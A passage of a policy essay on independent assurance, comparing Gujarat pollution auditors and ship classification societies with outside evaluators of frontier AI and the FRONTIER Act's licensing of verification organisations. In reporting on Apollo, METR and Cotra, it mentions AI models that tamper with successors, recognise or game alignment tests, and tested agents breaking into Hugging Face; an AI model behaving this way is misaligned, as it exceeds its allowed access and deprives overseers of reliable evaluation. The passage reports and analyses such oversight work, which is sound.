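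Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of factories under the old system. The results differed most for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit, and 73 percent of their readings fell just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

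Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. These auditors could report far more accurately when they had reason to. This counts against the pessimistic view, which Duflo and colleagues trace to psychological research, that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial.

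Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. For one measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average reading of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it was at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

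A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The regulator's enforcement plausibly explains why the difference was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a serious penalty.

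A second part of the project tested more frequent government inspection. Duflo and colleagues give preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the project's funders. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution and more inspections do not.

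In the simple model, random assignment removed the threat of dismissal, and backchecks raised the chance of exposure. Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a single package because they had too few factories to test them separately. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two mattered more, or whether random assignment, central payment or backchecks would have worked alone.

Some evidence suggests that two of the parts had effects of their own. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped when accuracy pay began in the second. Auditors who had recently faced a backcheck at a factory under the old system also became more accurate at other such factories. Neither comparison was randomised in the way the main one was. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a side payment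 from the factory, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

Reputation had some value in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by Duflo and colleagues, found that some auditors did good work under the old system. These auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. A minority of factories may thus have paid extra for an auditor the regulator trusted. The reputation reply predicts such payments, but they were not enough to make the market as a whole reliable.

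### From pollution readings to AI risk

A chimney reading is much easier to check than a judgement about AI risk. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, and if the two readings repeatedly differ by a lot in the same direction, someone is probably misreporting. Auditors in Gujarat misreported even these readings when nobody checked them. Certifiers whose judgements are harder to check have more room to favour a client and are less likely to be caught.

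Some AI safety work can be checked independently, as a chimney reading can. If an assurer reports that a model refuses to help design a pathogen, a second team with access to the same version can repeat the test. That team can also check whether the developer ran a promised evaluation before release. Random backchecks could work for claims like these much as they did in Gujarat.

They would work less well for the FRONTIER Act's central question, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest and competent assurers could disagree about that, so a difference between them would not show that either had favoured the client. Paying assurers for accuracy could even do harm, because without a known correct answer it would reward them for agreeing with the second team, and the safest way to agree is to report the conventional view.

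Ten years without a catastrophe would also do little to show whether an assurer had underestimated the risk. Suppose an assurer puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one.

The problem may also be less severe elsewhere than in Gujarat. Auditors there were numerous and cheap, with 42 firms working in the first year, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They suggest that in a market with a few large certifiers, each has more reason to protect its reputation, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also say that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would probably apply to an assurer learning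 how a frontier developer trains and tests its models.

A government could use random assignment and payment from a central pool even for judgements that nobody can check against a true reading. These measures would remove the developer's power to dismiss an assurer for an unwelcome report, but the developer could still offer the assurer's staff well-paid jobs the following year.

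## How frontier AI assurers are chosen, paid and given access

Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside assurers into their offices in late 2026. Each company chose its own assurers and negotiated terms with them, much as a shipowner chooses a classification society. Fees matter less than they do in ship classification, because some of the best-known AI assurers refuse money from the companies they examine. Access matters more, because a surveyor can inspect a hull in any dry dock, while only the developer can show an assurer an unreleased model, its training records or the software that monitors it.

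### From finished models to the developer's offices

Until recently, assurers mostly tested models that were almost ready for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked at the company. OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of a model, in some cases with fewer safety restrictions, and they ran their own tests for dangerous abilities. It also asked outsiders to review its methods. Before releasing a model that anyone could download, OpenAI trained a version to find out how dangerous the model could become, and it changed that procedure after the reviewers pointed out gaps. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

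OpenAI also controlled what these assurers could publish. They signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which covered confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract extracts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an assurer bound by that clause would need permission to disclose the terms it had worked under.

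Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models work against their developers, thinks such testing comes too late. It points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with harmful aims could act during that time or tamper with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't reveal. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually see.

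In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge that month. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have interpreted these promises differently.

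### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, although it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the evidence would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. If an outside team sees that evidence, the public can at least read the team's conclusions and reasoning.

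A bank supervisor works for a regulator and cannot be removed by the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it to. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Doing so would probably bring Anthropic bad publicity, since it made its promise in public. That gives METR some protection, though much less than a law would.

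METR's finances are more reassuring. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But AI companies give it large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

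A developer that fell out with METR could therefore still hurt it without withholding a fee. METR would lose the tokens and, more importantly, the access that makes its reports worth funding. The loss would be smaller than for an assurer that depended on one company's payments, because METR would keep its donors and has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. But some of METR's donors give heavily to work on the dangers of AI, and may forgive an exaggerated warning more readily than a missed one. The underwriters who ran the Green Book had a similar reason to prefer harsh grades.

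Personal independence is harder to secure. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges notes that the accounting profession would generally consider auditors conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain.

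Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and a rule as strict as the accountants' might disqualify many of those people. Lloyd's Register had a similar problem with surveyors who knew the local shipbuilders, and eventually moved surveyors regularly from port to port. An AI assurer could rotate its staff between developers, but would lose some of the knowledge they had built up at each one.

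Besides METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged, when it announced this payment, that pooled or government funding would be better.

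Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial test, because it has clients in many industries and one evaluation contract must be a small part of its income. A new company that only evaluated Claude would fail that test.

### What METR reported and what readers could see

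Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews sections of them. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the February report (METR, 2026). The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix listed the differences between the versions so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

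METR's reviews of the August report are a better test of METR's independence, because it disagreed with more of what Anthropic had written. The first review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026. METR thought this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and little of it to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

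METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. METR based these criticisms partly on examples that the published report left out. Those examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two more documents followed on 5 November, both by METR and about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also thought the August report had understated how much research was accelerating. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated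 that on tasks with a clear definition of success, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

An assurer anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have published these criticisms. But METR agreed each time that the risk was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. The reviews therefore can't show whether METR would have disagreed if that had threatened a product release. METR also doesn't issue certificates, so it had none to withhold. Its influence depends on how Anthropic and the public react to what it writes.

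Readers of the November assessment also had to take much of it on trust. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

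If a shipowner crossed out the thickness measurements after a surveyor declared the hull sound, outsiders would know the surveyor's opinion but couldn't check it. The problem is worse at Anthropic because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledges, had several plausible interpretations, and two experts who saw all of it might have reached different estimates. The redactions give outsiders less reason to be sure that METR wouldn't have approved an unsafe model, though they don't suggest that it would have.

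Redaction had mattered less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR could assure readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in places that the report marked. The November study concerned the pace of Anthropic's own research, which a competitor would want to know. Assurers may face heavier redaction as they move from testing models to examining how companies build them.

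The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in her own name, thinks the discussion of auditing has run ahead of the science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may simply have learned in training how to pass them. Cotra concludes that safety standards can't develop if the public has to rely on judgements whose basis it can't see. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

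Classification societies developed their rules by comparing ships that lasted with ships that failed, and any shipyard could measure a ship's plates. If the evidence about AI risk stays inside each company, a second assurer can't learn from the first one's mistakes. Anthropic could reply that publishing all the evidence would speed up the race that worries Cotra. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to other assurers or to a government office under the same duty of secrecy.

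### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a limited task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether safeguards would notice; six staff for four months | Two public reports |
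| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A public report on released models only |

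The fullest account of the terms is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Under these terms, Transluce's staff will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

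Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. This matches OpenAI's policy in 2025, when it offered all its assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, and never made payment depend on the result. Some assessors declined. Free computing is still valuable to an assurer that refuses money, but here it mostly covers what Transluce would otherwise have to buy to examine OpenAI's models, so it gives Transluce little reason to be lenient. Free computing that an assurer could use for unrelated research would be closer to a fee.

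OpenAI can read the Transluce report before publication and ask Transluce to delay it or remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, the pilot's public report will leave out the models that may matter most. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

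Disputes over access or redactions go first to OpenAI's executives and then, as a last resort, to the same committee. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so an assessor cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI's own organisations. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and it may well be more detached than the managers it oversees. By contrast, shipowners held only a third of the votes on the 1834 committee of Lloyd's Register.

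Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one engineer's mistaken remark, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

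These terms are better than those of 2025, when OpenAI approved publications in advance and the contract was confidential, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its more modest commitment under the White House accord. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

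Goodfire differs from the other assessors because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. To Mowshowitz this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But if a client might buy an assurer, the assurer's owners have far more at stake than a fee, and they would gain nothing by antagonising the likely buyer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which usually delay a person's move from one employer to the other, but these measures would do less about the sale of a whole company.

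None of these arrangements comes near the top of the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the top level, an auditor can rule out material deception by the company. An assessor that must ask OpenAI for each additional record can report a refusal, but it can't know about a record that nobody mentioned. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because its staff can look around for themselves, but Anthropic decides which of them come in and how long they stay.

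### What the law would change

Developers give all of this access voluntarily, and they don't have to use an assurer at all. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require audits of large developers from January 2028, but it doesn't designate anyone to approve the auditors. California's SB 813 provides for approved independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers may choose to use.

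The federal FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory and license the assessors. The House text sets different rules for the annual compliance audit and the continuing assessment by an IVO.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
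| Qualification | Demonstrated competence | Government licence |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must demonstrate independence from the AI industry |
| Fee | May not depend on the result | Left to regulations on conflicts and funding |
| Limits on access | The developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require reading on its premises | Only reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
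| Who receives the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organisation's proposed tests and methods, how it would check that developers had corrected faults, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also list the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. An IVO would propose its own standards, much as a classification society writes its own rules. But the Under Secretary would have to judge every element of the plan adequate and would set minimum requirements for all assessments.

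The IVO would also have to report its sources of funding and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The requirement that it be independent of the AI industry will be hard to interpret, because an IVO that assesses only the largest developers, and is paid by them, would get all its income from that industry. The section on IVOs requires the developer to "retain" one but does not settle who pays or on what terms. The regulations could cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one client. But a specialist IVO with five clients of equal size would get 20 percent of its income from each, so a 10 percent cap would exclude it and favour large firms with other business, such as Accenture.

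A very large developer would be legally required to give an IVO the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing. That would be painful for a developer just above the revenue threshold, which earns about $4.6 million a day on average, but the largest developers could afford it more easily. Any material limit on the IVO's access would have to appear in the report.

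The timetable gives the developer little chance to hide a bad finding. If an IVO delivered its report on 1 March, the government would receive it the same day. The developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation, and the IVO would have seven days after that to judge whether the response was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the government a summary containing that judgement, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

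Simultaneous delivery matters because a client who sees the report first can ask for changes before anyone else has read it. But the section on IVOs does not forbid an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer, and an IVO that works with a company all year is likely to do so. Requiring IVOs to keep every draft they share would let the government see what had changed.

The developer could still redact the public version of a report, but it would no longer have the final say. It could remove material only where reasonably necessary, for example to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. Federal officials could see the full report and its supporting evidence on request.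 Under these rules Anthropic might still have kept METR's most informative evidence from the public in November, but it would have had to satisfy an official who could read that evidence. The public could not get the full report through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts these reports.

The bill is less clear about the compliance audit. One provision has the developer send officials a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while another requires the developer to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted. Congress would need to reconcile the two, because officials who saw only the redacted report could not check the auditor's work.

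### When an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from it in an important way, or if a change compromised the IVO's independence. Outdated methods and failure to meet its legal duties would also be grounds for revocation. Most unusually, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The only exception would be if the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out the remedy.

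This gives an IVO a strong reason to put bad news in writing. In the previous section's simple model, if the certifier with five large clients lost its licence when exposed, and so all its future fees instead of half, honesty would be more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeded 8 percent, down from 16 percent. That is still four times the chance assumed in the example. Because the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits, the licence is most of what a careless IVO would have to lose.

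The government could revoke a licence before a disaster happened, because the test is whether the risk was acceptable. But to do so, the Under Secretary would have to conclude that a model's risks outweighed its benefits after a licensed expert body had concluded the opposite. If only two or three IVOs existed, revoking one licence might leave some developers without an assessor. The drafters seem aware of the problem. They would have the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence.

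Developers also want a say in these rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act that Mowshowitz considered stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would also have overridden a good deal of state law. Influence over the rules is one way an inspected party can weaken an inspector without paying him, although any company may propose legislation and Anthropic knows more about evaluating models than most legislators do.

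### Who else could pay

The best argument for letting developers pay is that they can do it now. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators and arranged to pay Accenture. Audits under the Illinois act don't begin until 2028. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer might not have to retain an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first available one. If models are improving as fast as METR estimates, several generations of them could appear in that time.

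Developers can also afford the expertise. An assurer has to recruit people whom developers also want to hire, and a government office paying civil-service salaries may struggle to do so. OpenAI says it offers assessors compensation because they need stable and sufficient funding. Developers' fees also spare taxpayers the expense of examining a risk that private companies create.

The last point supports making developers bear the cost, but they could do so without each paying an assurer of its own choice. In a pooled arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay assurers. A levy of 1 percent on AI spending, which is small by the industry's standards, would raise at least $100 million over three years from each developer big enough to need an IVO. METR, by comparison, raised $71 million from donors in six months. The FRONTIER Act would already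 charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to pay for assessments.

A voluntary pool would be easier to set up than a compulsory levy, but developers could also leave it more easily. If one developer supplied a third of the money and threatened to withdraw after a harsh report, every assurer funded by the pool would have reason to worry, including those that had never examined that developer. A compulsory levy or government funding from general taxation would avoid this problem, but tax-funded assurers would depend on legislators to renew their budget each year.

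Paying assurers from pooled or public money does not settle who chooses them. The Gujarat reform changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen. METR and Transluce show that an assurer can do without a developer's money and still need its permission for access. A common fund would do little to reduce that dependence if each developer could still choose which assurer to admit.

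## Flags of convenience and the choice of a lenient jurisdiction

A shipowner chooses a government as well as a certifier. A Greek owner who registers a ship in Liberia makes Liberia responsible for its safety, and Liberia usually authorises a classification society, which the owner also pays, to inspect it. If AI companies could choose their regulators in the same way, the strict parts of a law like the FRONTIER Act would bind only the developers that chose to stay under it.

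### Open registries and flags of convenience

A registry is open if it accepts ships that foreigners own or control. A closed registry requires some tie to the country, through either the owners or the crew. A flag of convenience is the flag of an open registry that owners choose for its low cost or light rules. Lawyers have never settled on an exact definition, but Osieke (1979), in *Flags of Convenience Vessels*, quotes six features that a British committee of inquiry under Lord Rochdale listed in 1970:

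- foreigners may own or control the country's merchant ships;
- registration is easy, often at a consulate abroad, and owners may move their ships to another registry whenever they like;
- the country taxes shipping income lightly or not at all, and normally charges only a registration fee and an annual fee based on tonnage;
- the country is small and has no need of so many ships, but the fees may add noticeably to its national income;
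- owners may hire foreign crews;
- the country has neither the power nor the staff to enforce national or international rules, and no wish to control the companies that own the ships.

Only the last feature concerns enforcement. A registry can welcome foreign owners, charge them little and still strike off ships that fail inspections. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, calls Liberia and the Marshall Islands respected open registries, although both countries have limited resources of their own.

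Owners can also save a lot under a foreign flag without skipping repairs. According to figures from the 1970s that Osieke cites, the annual payroll for a typical crew of 32 on an American-flagged tanker or bulk carrier was about $1.75 million, compared with about $240,000 for a Filipino crew of 30. An owner paying American wages therefore had a strong reason to leave the American flag even if the new registry enforced every safety rule.

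### How the law leaves enforcement to the flag state

On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state has authority over a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships (article 91) and obliges it to exercise effective control over them (article 94). Its duties include having qualified surveyors inspect each ship and making sure it follows generally accepted international safety rules. A government that believes a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate the matter.

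Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state, but does not define the term. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission had proposed that other states need not recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing, but governments dropped that clause two years later. Guinea tried to revive the idea in a case over a ship called the *Saiga*, arguing that it did not have to treat the ship as belonging to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because that country had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the argument in 1999. It held that the requirement is meant to help flag states carry out their duties and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration.

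No binding international rules govern how a state registers ships. A 1986 treaty would have set common standards for registries, including on ownership and management, but it needs 40 member states with more than a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect. According to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, only 15 states had joined by March 2020.

A registry can profit from this freedom. Suppose a small country charges 20 cents per ton a year and attracts 1,000 ships of 50,000 tons each. The registry earns $10,000 per ship, or $10 million a year. Sending its own surveyors to every ship might cost half of that. Authorising classification societies to do the surveys costs it almost nothing, because the shipowners pay them.

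If one of the registry's few officials reinspects an old tanker and demands $500,000 of repairs that the classification society had let pass, the owner can move the tanker to another registry. Losing that tanker's $10,000 in fees hardly matters, but if the owners of 200 other old ships hear of it and leave too, the registry loses a fifth of its income. Drame (2005) argues in *Port State Control as a Deterrent to Substandard Shipping* that dependence on fees leaves such registries with little inclination to police their clients. The coastal states that suffer from oil spills have a strong reason to act, but traditionally had little legal power over foreign ships.

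A flag state is supposed to check the work of the classification society, which the shipowner pays. But a registry without technical staff can't tell whether a society has done its work well, and a registry afraid of losing ships may not want to find out. The ship then nominally has two inspectors, but the owner chose both and can replace either.

Delegation can work if the registry is willing to act on what it learns. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a modern registry can rely on a few offices in major ports, reputable classification societies, cooperation with other governments and its power to strike off bad ships, instead of a navy or consulates around the world. Private companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, so private management does not by itself make a registry lax.

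### The growth of the open registries

American owners began registering ships in Panama in the 1920s. *The Impact of the Flag of Convenience Regime into Shipping Industry* (Pham, 2024) links the move to American laws from the 1910s that regulated sailors' hours and pay and required lifeboats and qualified seamen. The first foreign ship on Panama's register, the *Belen Quezada*, smuggled alcohol during Prohibition.

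Liberia overtook the United Kingdom as the largest registry in 1968. According to Osieke, Liberia's fleet grew from 997 ships to 2,060 between 1960 and 1971, and Panama's grew from 607 to 1,031. Drame puts the share of the world fleet under flags of convenience at 9 percent in 1950 and 50 percent in 2000. Today the share is more than 70 percent by tonnage. These figures are based on different lists of countries, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

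UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports in *Maritime and other transport* that the world's ships could carry 2.5 billion tons on 1 January 2026. Ships registered in Liberia accounted for 447 million tons (18 percent), those in Panama for 350 million (14 percent) and those in the Marshall Islands for 318 million (13 percent). Companies in Greece, China and Japan own the largest fleets. Panama's registry has hardly grown in the past decade, while those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands have expanded rapidly.

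### A race to the bottom or to the middle

Shipowners can leave a registry whose rules they dislike, which gives registries a reason to relax those rules. DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, found that this had not led registries to abandon enforcement, because governments, international organisations and trade unions had made low standards expensive by shutting bad ships out of ports and markets. Open registries raised their standards in response, and traditional maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat. DeSombre calls the result a competition for the middle ground.

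The traditional maritime countries lowered their standards mainly by creating second registries. Norway opened one in 1987, and France, Britain and the Netherlands followed. Owners could keep a European flag while hiring foreign crews under looser labour laws. Drame explains that governments did this to stop shipowners from leaving, so the prospect of departures changed the rules even for ships that stayed.

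Recent evidence also suggests that the largest open registries are not the worst. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' trade body, scores flag states every year on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark. The table deserves some caution, because shipowners are the registries' customers and a country can ratify a treaty without enforcing it. The port inspection results are less open to this doubt, because port inspectors do not work for the registries.

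Panama's record is mixed. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reports that it is on the middle list of the European port-inspection system and the best list of the Asia-Pacific one. Panama found that tankers, bulk carriers and general cargo ships more than 15 years old accounted for over 70 percent of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025. It then imposed age limits, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 percent. Its willingness to give up old ships suggests that the registry considers more than the current year's fees.

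The economist Guillaume Vuillemey finds that shipping companies have systematically used flags of convenience to escape regulation and possible lawsuits. They also put each ship into a separate subsidiary, which leaves accident victims with little to claim against. When a ship is to be scrapped, they use "last-voyage flags" to avoid responsibility for how it is done.

Both accounts can be true. DeSombre is mainly concerned with the standards ships have to meet, while Vuillemey also looks at who pays when something goes wrong, and a well-maintained ship can still have an owner whom nobody can sue. If exclusion keeps standards up, as DeSombre argues, standards should fall when owners stop caring about exclusion. The last-voyage flags support this, because a ship on its way to the breakers no longer needs access to ports. Western sanctions on Russia have since created a large fleet of ships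 whose owners don't care about exclusion either.

### Tankers that cannot use a good flag

At the end of 2022, Western governments capped the price at which their companies could help ship Russian crude oil. Russia turned to a group of ageing tankers with obscure owners, now known as the shadow fleet. Estimates of its size range from about 600 tankers to more than 1,900 ships, depending on what is counted. Many of these ships are under sanctions, so a respectable flag would not get them into Western ports.

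In *Flags of Deceit*, Brunila (2026) compared the past and current flags of about 800 sanctioned ships, using data from February 2026. Brunila counted a ship that had flown several flags as a fraction of a ship under each one, so the totals below are rounded sums of fractions.

| Flag | Sanctioned ships gained from other flags | Sanctioned ships lost to other flags |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
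| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

The figures fit a general move from established open registries to newer and laxer ones, with Panama as a large exception. They don't show when each ship moved, so some may have left Malta or Liberia in an ordinary sale years before the sanctions. The data also list more than one current flag for some ships, which could inflate Panama's total. Brunila found few clear age differences between ships under different flags, but the sample includes only sanctioned ships, so it can't show how they compare with the rest of the world's fleet.

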